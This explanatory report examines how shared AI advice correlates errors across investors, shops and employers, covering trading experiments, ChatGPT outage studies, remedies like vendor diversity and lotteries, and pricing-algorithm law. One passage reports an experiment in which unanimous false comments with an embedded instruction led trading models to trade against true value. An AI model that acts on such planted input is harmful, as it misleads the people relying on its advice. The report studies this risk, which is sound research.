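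Ross and colleagues gave seven models the same 64 trading situations to see what the models have in common when they receive the same facts. The situations differed in the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. The researchers removed the part of each model's trades that the gap explained, then measured how closely the remainder moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

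The remainder was more strongly correlated in pairs of models with higher general ability. Ability accounted for 48% or 58% of the variation in correlation between pairs, depending on the benchmark used. Coming from the same vendor made no significant difference. Averaging more models could reduce the variance of the remainder to no less than about half that of a single model, so ten models would cancel out errors about as well as two independent ones.

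*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of AI trading research, describes a study that found ten AI forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. That implies a correlation of about 0.68 between the forecasters, close to the 0.65 for models that rated résumés.

The finding on vendors is weaker than the one on ability. Only a few pairs of the seven models come from the same company, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. Each model also appears in six pairs, so the 21 comparisons are not independent. In the much larger leaderboard tests described earlier, sharing a vendor did increase agreement on wrong answers.

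Ross and colleagues then put models into a simulated market for one asset. Its true value started at 100, jumped to 120 after a third of the rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. The other traders bought and sold at random. As models replaced random traders, the average distance between the price and the true value (the tracking error) fell steadily for all three models tested. The most capable of the three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, left the largest error because it traded the most cautiously. A market of informed people would have been a harder test than one of random traders.

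In the next experiment, every trader also read eight comments each round, all claiming that the information about true value was 25% to 30% too high and that traders should use a lower figure. When the true value jumped to 120, these comments implied a value below 100, so the models tended to sell an asset they should have bought. With only models trading, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders. The share of the models' trades that pushed the price towards the true value fell from 100% under neutral comments to between 42% and 68% under the false ones, depending on the model.

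The experiment is better evidence about shared false information than about language models. The comments were unanimous and included an instruction, and Ross and colleagues did not test whether people would have resisted them. But something similar could happen outside finance. If a false report of a flour shortage reaches the top of the search results, assistants that search the web could pass it to hundreds of bakeries on the same morning. The bakeries would then cause a real shortage by stocking up.

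Models may also misjudge crises in the same direction. In the transcript of an Atlanta Fed panel, *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026), Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and MIT research fellow, described simulations based on seven thinly disguised episodes from financial history, including the Great Depression. The models underreacted to the serious crises and overreacted to trivial events. Kedrosky gave no figures and called the work experimental. If the pattern holds for business advice, many owners could get the same reassurance when they most need to act.

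### When ChatGPT went down

ChatGPT outages have provided the most direct test with real people. Xiaoxue He's *When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (2026) examines 21 full outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US stock trading hours. They lasted from 16 to 390 minutes, with an average of about 101. If investors were relying on ChatGPT, their trading should have changed while it was down.

The study compares each five-minute interval of an outage with the same five minutes on the previous five trading days, for the same stock. On March 20, 2023, for example, ChatGPT failed at 12:41, and the comparison covers the rest of that trading day. The matching afternoons were March 13, 14, 16 and 17, because there was a separate outage on March 15. This design controls for differences between companies and for the usual changes in trading over the day. The sample covers 2,340 stocks and about 1.6 million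 intervals.

| Measure | During outages, compared with matched periods |
|---|---|
| Individual investors' trading volume | down 5.6% |
| Number of their trades | down 6.3% |
| Price movement caused by trades | down 15% |
| Cost of trading (effective spread) | down 4.4% |
| Volatility within five-minute intervals | down 9.0% |
| Volatility specific to single companies | down 12.1% |
| Volatility shared by an industry | down 20.6% |
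| Volatility shared by the whole market | down 27.5% |

Investors also seemed to disagree more during outages, and stocks moved less in step. The strongest common movement among stocks in the same industry accounted for 14.1% of the variation in their returns, compared with 20.8% in matched periods. In He's interpretation, ChatGPT normally pushes individual investors towards similar views, so their mistakes move the whole market instead of cancelling out. The shared parts of volatility fell by the largest proportion, as expected from the correlation floor.

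The study also tests whether the similar trading was well informed. If it was, prices should have stayed where the trades pushed them. In normal periods, stocks that individual investors sold heavily kept falling for about 15 minutes, then recovered over the next three to five days, which suggests the sellers had overreacted. This pattern was weaker during outages. The evidence for the difference is weak, because most estimates are significant only at the 10% level, and purchases showed no such reversal.

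Part of the harm may have come from fewer people trading against the trend. Individual investors tend to buy what has just fallen and sell what has just risen, which makes it easier for others to trade. This tendency was stronger while ChatGPT was down. Similarly, a supplier benefits when an independent shop buys surplus stock that other shops have stopped ordering.

Several checks support the result. The fall in trading remained after the study excluded days with company news or major economic announcements, and the same test on the day before each outage found no significant effect. When OpenAI gave a cause for an outage, it was unrelated to the stock market, such as a software bug or a power failure.

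He lists four limits:

- The evidence comes from ChatGPT alone. Investors who switched to another assistant during an outage would make the measured effect smaller than the true one.
- The study has no record of what investors asked or what ChatGPT answered.
- It has no data on individual accounts, so it cannot link one person's use of ChatGPT to that person's trades.
- It covers only stocks that individual investors trade actively.

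Some of the listed results call for caution. The study measures disagreement indirectly, by unusual trading volume, and these measures rose while individual investors were trading less, so other traders may account for some of the rise. Individual investors' orders did not become significantly more or less one-sided, although ChatGPT would be expected to make them more one-sided if it sent everyone in the same direction. Their orders did swing more between buying and selling during outages, which fits He's account.

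The effect on market volatility is also surprisingly large. Individual investors traded about a twentieth less during outages, but volatility shared by the whole market fell by more than a quarter. Outages may have changed trading by professionals, who use ChatGPT too. Market volatility is the same for every stock, so despite the 1.6 million intervals, the independent evidence on it comes from only 21 outages, and the direction of the result is more credible than its exact size.

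Two related studies found benefits from ChatGPT. Cheng and colleagues (2025), whom He cites, also used outages and concluded that ChatGPT helped investors make better-informed trades. Even-Tov and colleagues (2025) studied Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT and found that the ban increased the correlation across holdings and made portfolios more volatile. If this refers to the holdings within each portfolio, ChatGPT had been helping people to diversify. That would be compatible with He's result, since investors can each diversify well but all do so in the same way and react to the same news.

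### Growing similarity of fund holdings

Large American investment managers report their holdings every quarter, so researchers can track how similar their portfolios are over time. In *AI Disclosures and Fund Return Comovement*, Meng and Chen (2026) examined the reports of 1,556 managers and found that their portfolios grew 67% more similar between 2013 and 2025. Without the ten largest stocks, the increase was 13%.

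A giant company's stock can make portfolios more alike even if nobody trades. Suppose two funds each hold 10% of their money in the same giant company and share no other holdings. If that company's share price triples and nothing else changes, its stock will make up 25% of both portfolios. Shops' product ranges could converge in the same way when one toy sells well everywhere, so a study of whether AI makes shops alike would need to look beyond the best sellers.

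The result also depends on how similarity is defined. Meng and Chen compared managers' active positions, meaning how their portfolios differ from a benchmark. The similarity of these positions rose by 228% when the benchmark was the combined portfolio of all managers, but by 28% when it was the average manager's portfolio. In a sample of managers with at least $500 million, whose membership changed over time, similarity rose by 421% with one benchmark and fell by 16% with the other.

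To look for a link with AI, Meng and Chen classified 1,067 managers' brochures by whether they mentioned using AI in investment research or decisions. Funds whose managers both mentioned AI moved together slightly less than funds whose managers did not, but the margin of error included zero. The brochures are a poor measure of AI use. A second AI classifier often disagreed with the first about which managers mentioned AI, and with its labels the difference became larger and statistically significant. Neither classification shows when a manager adopted AI or which model it uses.

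Funds whose managers mention AI may trade more alike when markets are under strain. In March 2020, August 2024 and April 2025, these funds sold the same stocks as each other more often than the comparison funds did, though all three differences could be due to chance. If the differences are real, they matter because advice can look diverse in ordinary months and still lead many firms to make the same mistake in a crisis.

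### Thousands of crypto accounts on one model

The closest case to many firms taking advice from the same AI model is a trading contest in early 2026. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis et al., 2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded real money in 12 joke cryptocurrencies for 21 days. Each account had its own AI agent, and all the agents used the same version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model. Owners could adjust five settings, such as risk appetite, and write a strategy in their own words.

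On March 1, 1,544 of the 3,454 active accounts (45%) bought the same token within one hour. Accounts' holdings also became more alike over the contest. The average overlap between two accounts, measured as the number of tokens both held divided by the number either held, rose from 0.30 to 0.47. The median account lost about half its money.

The rules of the contest probably caused some of this similarity. The organisers regularly eliminated the weakest token, which left fewer to choose from, and any crowd of traders might rush to buy a new token. Barton and colleagues also count 3,878 "sell cascades", in which at least ten accounts sold within ten minutes. These need not be information cascades. The accounts made about 300,000 trades, or roughly eight per token in an average ten minutes, so ten sales close together are not unusual. Without a second contest in which the agents ran on different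 models, nobody can say how much the shared model contributed.

A later system from the same laboratory gives clearer evidence of a cause. Its agents, most of which also ran on a single model, could trade about 100 assets, but a list on their screens showed only nine: the top three by price gain, by loss and by trading volume. The agents chose from this list in 46.5% of new trades, compared with about 9% expected by chance. The asset ranked third for gains got 1.75 times as many trades as the fourth, which was not on the list, although the two were statistically alike in other respects. Business software often displays similar lists. If an assistant shows every shop the same three trending products, the list alone could lead the shops to place similar orders, whichever model the assistant uses.

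The agents in this system also handled risk in a similar way. The median trade used borrowing to multiply the stake by five, whether the asset's price was stable or volatile. The median loss rose from about 0.1% on the least volatile sixth of trades to 1% on the most volatile sixth. An AI ordering assistant could make the same kind of mistake by recommending the same safety stock for bread, which has steady demand, as for umbrellas, whose demand varies with the weather.

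### Why less imitation and more common error can coexist

Hansen and Lee found less herding with AI and He found more synchronised trading, but they measured different things. Hansen and Lee tested whether traders set aside their own signals to follow others, and they kept those signals independent. In the outage study, He measured whether investors moved together, whatever the reason. He calls the result "GenAI-induced herding" but stresses that it comes from a shared source, not imitation.

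The ChatGPT outages help separate the effect of shared advice from that of investors copying each other. During an outage, investors can still watch prices, read forums and copy their friends. If copying had caused the common movement, that movement should have continued, or even grown as people looked for other guidance. It weakened instead, as one would expect if ChatGPT was the cause. The separation isn't perfect, because some investors may have been using ChatGPT to find out what everyone else was buying.

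The same happened in the earlier example of 50 towns, where owners copied their neighbours less once they used a model but made a larger shared error nationally. Whether shared advice helps or harms a trade depends on how good the advice is and how much the owners learned from one another before.

### What carries over to shops and workshops

Prices in a town react much more slowly than prices on an exchange, which affects both copying and common errors. In a third version of Hansen and Lee's experiment, the price stayed at 50 whatever traders did, much as a wholesaler's list price stays the same while shops place their orders. Herding is then profitable once purchases outnumber sales by two, so copying makes more sense for shop owners than for investors. The AI models still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions, so an owner who relies on one may copy neighbours less than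 they should.

Shared errors also last longer among local shops than in financial markets. The overreactions in He's study reversed within days, because other investors can profit by trading against a wrong price. When every shop in a region has ordered too many toys, the surplus may stay in storerooms until the January sales. A competing shop can gain by ordering fewer, but only if its owner knows that the others have ordered too many.

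On the other hand, investors who misjudge a company all affect the same share price, whereas shops' errors usually don't combine. Two cafés in different towns that bake too many pastries have no effect on each other. Their errors add up only at a supplier they share, so the closest parallel to the fall in market-wide volatility is in the orders that a national wholesaler receives.

Shops also have more information of their own. Two investors who ask about the same company want to predict the same profits, while two bakeries have different customers. In the outage study, the effect on investors' overreaction was weaker for companies with a lot of recent news, perhaps because ChatGPT's answers varied more when there was more news to draw on. An owner who gives the model detailed sales records may likewise get advice that differs more from what other owners get, though perhaps only modestly,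 as in the strategy experiments.

AI use is probably lower among shops too. Surveys cited by He put the share of individual investors who use generative AI for investment decisions above 40%, while roughly 8% to 23% of small firms use it for planning or strategy. Kedrosky reported simulations in which markets began to move in step once AI traders made up about 6% of the market. That threshold doesn't obviously apply to shops, because the simulated traders watched the whole market and adapted continuously, while most shop owners ask AI for advice occasionally and see only their own sales.

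Thierry Foucault, a professor of finance, raised another concern on the same Atlanta Fed panel that may matter more for small firms in the long run. He argued that cheap data can reduce the effort people put into finding things out for themselves. With Olivier Dessaint and Laurent Frésard, he found that stock analysts' short-term earnings forecasts had improved while their forecasts for several years ahead had worsened, and linked this to the spread of new kinds of data. A shop owner with a decent free forecast might likewise stop asking regular customers what they plan to buy. Her own order may be no worse, but the wholesaler would lose an independent estimate that helped cancel out other shops' mistakes.

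Outages can't be used to test shops as they were used to test investors, because a 101-minute outage can change an afternoon's trading but hardly affects a holiday order that an owner can place the next day. A wholesaler could instead compare its customers' orders before and after a popular assistant switches to a new model. If the shops that use the assistant all changed their orders in the same direction within a few weeks, and similar shops that don't use it did not, that would be the first direct evidence of a common error among small firms.

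## Ways to make advice more varied

A remedy for shared mistakes has to lower the correlation floor σ²ρ, and lowering ρ doesn't do that if σ² rises in proportion. Suppose 1,000 shops follow one model whose recommended orders are typically 10% off, with ρ = 0.6 between any two shops. Their average order is then typically 7.7% off. If each owner also independently raised or lowered the order at random, typically by 10%, ρ would fall to 0.3. But each shop's typical error would rise to 14%, and the average order would still be about 7.7% off, because the random changes would mostly cancel out across shops while the model's mistake would remain.

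Choosing at random would help the 300 bakeries that all want the same backup mill, because anything that sends them to different mills relieves the crowding. Fixing bad forecasts, however, requires other information.

### Using several vendors

Suppose k vendors each serve an equal share of a large number of firms. Two firms picked at random use the same vendor with probability 1/k, and their errors then have the correlation ρ(within). Otherwise the correlation is ρ(between). The average correlation is therefore

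ρ = ρ(within)/k + ρ(between)(1 − 1/k).

Suppose the correlation between two firms' errors is 0.6 if they use the same vendor and 0.4 if they use different vendors. Splitting the firms evenly among four vendors then lowers the average correlation, ρ, from 0.6 to 0.15 + 0.30 = 0.45. The spread of the average error depends on the square root of ρ, so it falls by only about 13%.

| Vendors with equal shares | Average correlation | Typical error of the average order | Reduction |
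|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 7.7% | – |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.1% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.45 | 6.7% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.42 | 6.5% | 16% |
| Unlimited | 0.40 | 6.3% | 18% |

When vendors have equal shares, adding a second one achieves half of the improvement possible from adding vendors. When shares are unequal, the sum of the squared shares replaces 1/k. If one vendor has 80% of the firms and three others have 10%, 5% and 5%, ρ is 0.53 and the reduction is only 6%. Paying consumers in the American card data are at least that concentrated on OpenAI. Because k counts foundation models, two brands built on the same model count once.

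The values 0.6 and 0.4 are illustrative. In the trading test by Ross and colleagues, averaging more models could at best roughly halve the variance, which implies a correlation of about 0.48 between models. Sharing a vendor made no significant difference in that test. Two shops using the same model would probably have more in common than two shops using different models from one company, so ρ(within) may still be the larger number. In Lee's pricing simulations, variety clearly helped only when each of the four sellers used a different model, and that result was borderline.

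Spreading shops across vendors also makes forecasts less accurate if some vendors have worse models. Suppose three of the four vendors have models that are typically 12% off instead of 10%. The average order is then about as far off as when every shop used the best model, and three quarters of the shops have worse forecasts.

A model that often disagrees with the others may do so because it knows less. Magic Numbers' *AI Model Groupthink* (2026) scored 12 models from 12 companies on how closely their "top three" recommendations matched the consensus of the other eleven. Scores ranged from 0.32 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.59 for a DeepSeek model, where 1 means complete agreement, and several of the lowest belonged to small, cheap models. Asked what colour to paint a bedroom, eleven models suggested green, cream or greige, and Gemini suggested terracotta. The site's author found such outliers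 more often interesting than better. The test is a personal project based on a few hundred questions, but its pattern fits the leaderboard result that more accurate models share more of their remaining mistakes.

An owner can also ask several vendors and average their answers. In the example, 40% of the error variance is common to all vendors, 20% is specific to one vendor's model and 40% is specific to one shop. If all 1,000 owners average the same four forecasts, the average order is typically 6.7% off, the same as when the shops split up among the four vendors. But each shop's own error falls from 10% to 9.2%, even if averaging does not reduce the shop-specific part. ρ is 0.53, compared with 0.45 when the shops split up, although the average order is no worse and each shop's own order is better.

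### Asking for a less obvious answer

Most small firms that pay for AI buy one service, so changing the question is cheaper than adding vendors. *When every AI model gives the same advice* (Neely, 2026) describes an experiment in which Cody Collier collected 127,918 replies to everyday questions from 65 models made by 30 companies. Of the replies about which book would change the asker's life, 73% named *Man's Search for Meaning*, and nine in ten replies about what to study recommended computer science. When Collier told the models to avoid the obvious answer, they converged on the same second answer.

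If every owner adds this instruction, they all move to the second choice, which is worse and just as crowded. If half of them add it, the owners split evenly between the two choices, and any two owners match about half the time. The instruction therefore works best while few owners use it, but an owner can't tell how many others do.

Specific detail about the person's situation and a random number to choose with both made the answers more varied in Collier's experiment. The experiment is one person's work, and its questions came without the earlier conversations or business software that an owner's assistant might have. An independent recount of the published data gave slightly different figures but the same pattern.

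Product names show that matching advice can cause problems outside a test. Schipper (2026), in *Why AI gives everyone the same name*, gave 19 models ten naming briefs and counted 505 runs. Nine of the models agreed on names such as Ledgerly, so switching among those nine would not have given a founder a different name. On GitHub, a website where developers store their code, the number of projects called Ledgerly rose from 10 to 803. Schipper named his own word game Glyphfall in February and then kept finding others with the same name. Two of their developers told him that an AI had come up with it.

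In investing, the obvious answer may be the right one. When Collier asked where to put $10,000, 98% of the answers that named anything recommended an index fund, which holds a small piece of every company in a market. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied American investors whose wealth-management platform added an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024, and linked their questions and the replies to their trades. Investors who began using the assistant moved towards index funds and away from single stocks by 7.6 percentage points. The expected return they gave up by diversifying too little fell by 0.43 percentage points, and by 1.01 points among the least diversified. Telling the assistant to avoid the obvious answer would probably have cost these investors money.

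### Drawing lots

Where several options are about equally good, choosing at random can spread people among them with little loss. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) argue in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* for random allocation when more people deserve a job, a medicine or a place than can get one. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that a person has a claim to something when fairness requires that they get it. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, giving it to either without a lottery ignores the other's claim. Broome thinks it implausible that fairness would require equal chances when claims are exactly equal but permit giving someone no chance when their claim is slightly weaker. He therefore proposes a lottery in which people with stronger claims have better odds.

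In the simplest version, Jain and colleagues give each applicant a claim between 0 and 1 and fill the places one at a time. An applicant's chance in each round is their claim divided by the total claims of everyone still waiting. Always taking the top-ranked applicant violates Broome's conditions because everyone else has no chance. A lottery with equal odds also violates them because it gives applicants with stronger claims no advantage.

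Their second argument is about uncertainty. A model only estimates how strong each person's claim is, and equally accurate models can disagree about the same person. In a standard set of American census records, the recorded features of 95% of people also occurred in the opposite income group. An employer who always chooses the person with the highest score therefore relies on a distinction that the data may not support. When many employers do this with the same model, they all make the same mistakes about the same people.

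Suppose three applicants have claims of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and five employers each make one offer. If all five choose the applicant with the strongest claim, the first gets five offers and the others get none. If each employer instead runs its own lottery weighted by the claims, the applicants' chances of getting no offer are 3%, 17% and 33%. But if the claims also measure how good a hire each person would be, the lottery lowers the average value of the chosen applicant from 0.5 to 0.38. With claims of 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, the average falls only from 0.36 to 0.335. Errors in the scores make the true loss smaller, because some of the top applicant's lead is luck. Jain and colleagues conclude that many ways of randomising hardly affect accuracy. In this example, that is true only when the scores are close.

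The draws must be separate. If a vendor held one lottery and sent the result to all five employers, the winner would again get five offers. Language models do badly at making separate random draws. In November 2026, *The Same Dice*, from Artificial Wasteland, a website built by copies of Anthropic's Claude, had 320 fresh copies of one Claude model each pick a number from 1 to 100. The copies were split into eight groups of forty. Some groups were asked only to pick a number, and others were asked to pick one that few of the other copies would choose.

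| Instructions to the forty copies | Most common answer | Different numbers given |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 37, given 40 times | 1 |
| Give a number few others will give | 60, given 18 times | 14 |
| The same, with a warning that their surroundings are shared | 58 and 86, given 9 times each | 14 |
| The same, with a private code for each copy | none more than twice | 32 |
| The same, with a shuffled list | none more than 3 times | 31 |
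| The same, with permission to use tools | none more than 4 times | 33 |
| Forty throws of a hundred-sided die | – | 33 on average |

Most copies in the second group looked for a source of randomness and found a session identifier. All forty had the same identifier, so many of them worked out the same number. About 22% of the pairs in that group matched, compared with 1% for real dice. People also favour certain numbers, but less strongly. When the pollster YouGov asked 2,241 British adults for a number from 1 to 10, a third chose seven, while all forty copies in the first group did.

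A random number therefore has to come from a source that other users don't share. The date would be a bad choice, because every bakery that asked on the morning of the flood would get the same number. The last two digits of a till receipt would work. A vendor could also shuffle the list of suppliers separately for each customer. This had no clear effect in the freight simulation, where some carriers were plainly better than others and list order mattered little.

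Another method is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each, then draw one at random outside the model using those probabilities. A model that always names the same mill when asked for one may list eight others when asked for nine. Suppose it gives the first four mills 30%, 20%, 15% and 10%, and the other five 5% each. If 300 bakeries draw with these odds, about 90 will call the first mill and 60 the second, still too many if each mill can take 50. Equal odds would send about 33 to each mill, but more bakeries would end up with a mill the model rates poorly.

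Making the random choice outside the model matters here too. In Ballestero and colleagues' experiment, model copies that picked at random from their own lists matched 12% of the time, while fair draws from 100 answers would match 1% of the time. Part of the gap arises because a few questions have fewer than 100 answers, and part probably because the models are bad at picking at random.

Asking the model for several demand forecasts with probabilities is useful because an owner needs the range of possible demand to work out the best stock order. But the owner should not order according to one forecast drawn at random from that range. If every shop did this, the random differences would average out across shops, and if the whole range were too high, the shops would still order too much in total.

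### The owner's own estimate

An owner's guess can be less accurate than the model's and still improve the order, because its errors are different. Suppose the owner's estimate is typically 15% off, independently of the model and of other owners, and the final order is the average of the two numbers. The result depends on whether the owner makes an estimate before or after seeing the model's number, because people tend to stay close to a figure they have already seen (anchoring). In the last row of the table, an owner who has seen the model's number shifts their estimate 80% of the way towards it before writing it down.

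| How the owner sets the order | Typical error of one shop | Typical error of the average order |
|---|---|---|
| Own estimate only | 15% | 0.5% |
| Model's number only | 10% | 7.7% |
| Writes own estimate first, then averages the two | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Sees the model's number first, then estimates and averages | 9.1% | 7.0% |

Writing the estimate first halves the error of the average order, but the shop itself hardly gains compared with seeing the model's number first. The figures are slightly too favorable to the owners, because people's errors are correlated too. At a correlation of 0.1 between the owners' own estimates, the average order in the third row would be 4.5% off. An estimate also takes time and some knowledge of the trade, and a new owner may be much further off than 15%. By the same calculation, a plain average of the owner's estimate and the model's number is more accurate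 than the model's number alone only if the owner's typical error is below about 17%.

Feeding the model the firm's own records is the other way to bring in private information. Neely advises companies to supply data, unusual sources and first-hand conversations that a competitor could not have used on the same morning. A shop's sales figures from last year are less useful for this than they seem, because a mild winter or a tax change will have moved every shop's sales in the same direction. A list of orders that customers have already placed for December contains more information specific to the shop.

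It is unclear how much such detail changes the advice. In *AI Financial Advice*, Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) asked a representative sample of adults to write their own requests for advice on spending and investing, gave these to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and simulated the lifetime results of following the replies. Vereckey, in *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, reports that the models encouraged saving and diversification but often adjusted too little to a shock such as unemployment. Similarly, a shop that tells its assistant it has lost its largest customer may get a forecast that is still too high. The advice did vary with people's gender, financial literacy and experience with language models, because these affected how they wrote their requests. But these differences may not match what each person needs, and they could leave the least knowledgeable owners with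 the worst advice.

Personal detail can even make decisions more alike. In *Your Portfolio on AI*, Gupta (2026), who supervised Baldinger's research, attributes the move into index funds to personalised advice. Investors whose portfolios were poorly diversified in different ways probably needed much the same correction, and an assistant that looked more closely at each portfolio could recommend it more often. Similarly, if many shops hold too much slow-moving stock, they would all do well to cut it, and advice based on their records would make them more alike.

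### Who pays for variety

In the earlier stock example, a shop loses about $10 of expected profit on an item when its order is typically 10 units off, and about $12 when it is typically 11 units off. Suppose one of 1,000 shops using the same model switches to a vendor whose slightly worse model is typically 11 units off. The switch costs the shop about $2 a season and reduces the typical error in the wholesaler's total, about 7,750 units, by about two units. No shop has a reason to switch, even if the shops and the wholesaler together would gain from it.

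If three quarters of the shops moved to three such vendors, the typical error in the total would fall from about 7,750 units to 7,210. The move would cost the shops about $1,500 a season in all, so the shops and the wholesaler together might well gain. They would if each unit of error costs the wholesaler more than about $2.80. Since the wholesaler gets the benefit, it could pay for the variety through a small discount, but it would have to know which model each shop uses.

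Writing down an estimate before asking the model saves the shop about $2 a season on the item, which may not cover the owner's time unless the same estimate serves many products. Writing it before rather than after seeing the model's number brings nearly all of the benefit to suppliers but is worth only about 20 cents to the shop.

Employers have even less reason to hold lotteries. An employer that draws the second-ranked applicant bears any loss in quality, while the benefit goes to people whom other employers would have turned down. A café owner might accept a draw between two applicants who seem equally good, since the café loses nothing by it and such draws already happen informally. The owner would not hire a clearly weaker waiter to make the town's labour market fairer.

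A bakery looking for a backup flour supplier gains by calling a different mill from the other bakeries. If 300 bakeries call a mill that can supply 50, each has a one in six chance of getting flour, while a bakery that calls a quieter mill is almost certain to get some. But owners don't know that the others are calling the same mill. An AI vendor that serves many of the bakeries could see the rush in its own traffic and send later customers to other mills, and those customers would welcome it. When there is no rush, the vendor has an incentive to give everyone the same advice, because a customer who tries two assistants will prefer the one that always names the best mill.

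## Disclosure and competition rules

Owners gain little by paying for variety, so any large change would probably have to come from vendors or the law. No government appears to have a rule aimed at correlated business decisions, but several regulate algorithms that set prices or screen job applicants. Many of these rules require firms to tell customers that an algorithm set a price or tell applicants that a tool assessed them, and regulators may also learn which model a firm relies on. Competition law instead restricts what a tool may do when competitors share it.

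| Rule | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RealPage judgment (US) | Limits one vendor's use of competing landlords' private data | A judge approved it in 2026 |
| California's AB 325 | Bans the use of shared pricing tools in a conspiracy, and forcing others to adopt their prices | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's rent-algorithm law | Bans landlords from following certain shared rent software | In force since December 15, 2025, but a judge blocked this ban on September 29, 2026 |
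| New York's price-disclosure law | Tells customers that an algorithm used their personal data to set a price | In force, with retailers' appeal apparently undecided |
| Federal Trade Commission policy | Would treat hidden use of personal data in pricing as a possible violation | Proposed |
| New York City's hiring-tool law | Tells applicants that a tool will assess them | In force, with enforcement since July 2023 |
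| EU AI Act, hiring tools | Tells applicants about the tool and gives regulators its documentation | Duties start on December 2, 2027 |

### The RealPage case

RealPage is the largest American provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings, according to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025). Two of its products, AI Revenue Management and YieldStar, drew on private records from competing landlords, including rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and acceptances, and occupancy forecasts. RealPage took these records from programs that landlords used to manage leases and collect rent. A third product, Lease Rent Options, relied on data that each landlord entered, which sometimes included sensitive private information.

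The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage, which sells rent-setting software, in August 2024 and added six property managers as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that landlords had broken antitrust law both by agreeing to share private data with RealPage and by agreeing to use software that they and RealPage knew would align their rents. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software, alleging that rival vendors could not compete without similar stores of private data.

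Some of the alleged alignment came from rules built into the software, which used competitors' data to calculate a lowest and a highest rent. Its recommendations could exceed the highest rent but not fall below the lowest. RealPage also held meetings at which competing landlords discussed pricing strategies.

The newspaper Newsday points out that landlords did not have to follow the recommendations. ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation preceded the lawsuits, reports prosecutors' claim that one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. That increase is not compared with rents in similar buildings that did not use the software. RealPage's lawyer said the company believed its use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

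The department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. Its main terms are these:

- *Live recommendations.* When the software recommends a rent, it may use public data and the landlord's own private data but not competitors' private data, with two narrow exceptions.
- *Training.* RealPage may train its models on private data that is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in effect. Existing models may distinguish between states but not between smaller areas, and new ones may not distinguish between places within the country at all.
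- *Price limits.* Landlords set the limits on rent changes, and the limits have to be symmetrical. If the software's range is $1,500 to $2,000 and the landlord lets rents go 5% above the top, the software must also let them go 5% below the bottom, to $1,425.
- *Acceptance.* RealPage may not require landlords to accept its recommendations or reward them for doing so.
- *Contact.* RealPage may not survey landlords for private data to use in its pricing, or discuss pricing strategies at its meetings about the software.
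- *Supervision.* A monitor checks compliance for three years, and the department may inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

RealPage paid no damages under this settlement and admitted no wrongdoing. Charlotte television station WSOC-TV reports that a judge has approved the settlement and that North Carolina's own case continues. Greystar, one of the country's largest landlords, has also settled with several states for $7 million and agreed not to use RealPage to set rents.

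Renters had separately sued RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators, and a court approved settlements of those cases in October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website (Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*).

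Most terms of the RealPage judgment would do nothing about shops that ask the same chatbot, which normally has no private data from competitors to pool. But one term covers shared advice even when it uses no private data. A new building has little rental history, so RealPage's software needs another way to estimate how demand responds to rent. It can borrow another building's records or use a synthetic demand curve, which is made up without private data. The judgment forbids RealPage from giving competing buildings with different owners the same borrowed records or the same synthetic curve, because the Justice Department saw this as a way of aligning prices.

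The same objection could apply to a chatbot that assumes the same demand for candles when it advises every gift shop in town. But the department based its terms on the facts of the rental market. It also let all of RealPage's customers keep using the same trained models, so their rents can still share those models' errors.

### State limits on shared pricing tools

California's AB 325 covers many more businesses. According to Counsel Stack's *California § 16729* (2026), the law bars anyone from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and from coercing others into adopting a price the algorithm recommends. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitor data to recommend or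 influence a price. The competitor data may be public.

A chatbot could fit this definition if it searches the web for nearby shops' prices, or if an owner types in a competitor's prices. Using it would still be legal unless the shops had conspired or someone had coerced a shop into following the advice. The law therefore does not reveal or reduce the correlation between the decisions of two florists who independently ask the same model.

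An earlier version of California's AB 325 might have covered firms that take advice from the same AI model. According to a California Assembly analysis, it would have banned anyone from using a common pricing algorithm if they knew, or should have known, that somebody else used it for similar products. A florist who heard that the shop across the road asked ChatGPT for prices could have broken the law by doing the same. Owners would have had good reason not to find out what their competitors used, and a public register of the models firms use could have put thousands of owners at risk. By July 2025, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325* (2025), the bill instead clarified that using such an algorithm to further a price-fixing conspiracy was illegal.

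Another part of the law could matter more to small firms. A plaintiff who alleges a conspiracy under California's antitrust law now only has to state facts that make the conspiracy plausible, and no longer needs facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. Two shops whose prices move together because they ask the same chatbot might therefore have to pay lawyers for longer before a court accepts that innocent explanation. The law firm Morgan Lewis doubts that federal courts will apply the easier standard, and expects that this could send more cases to California's own courts.

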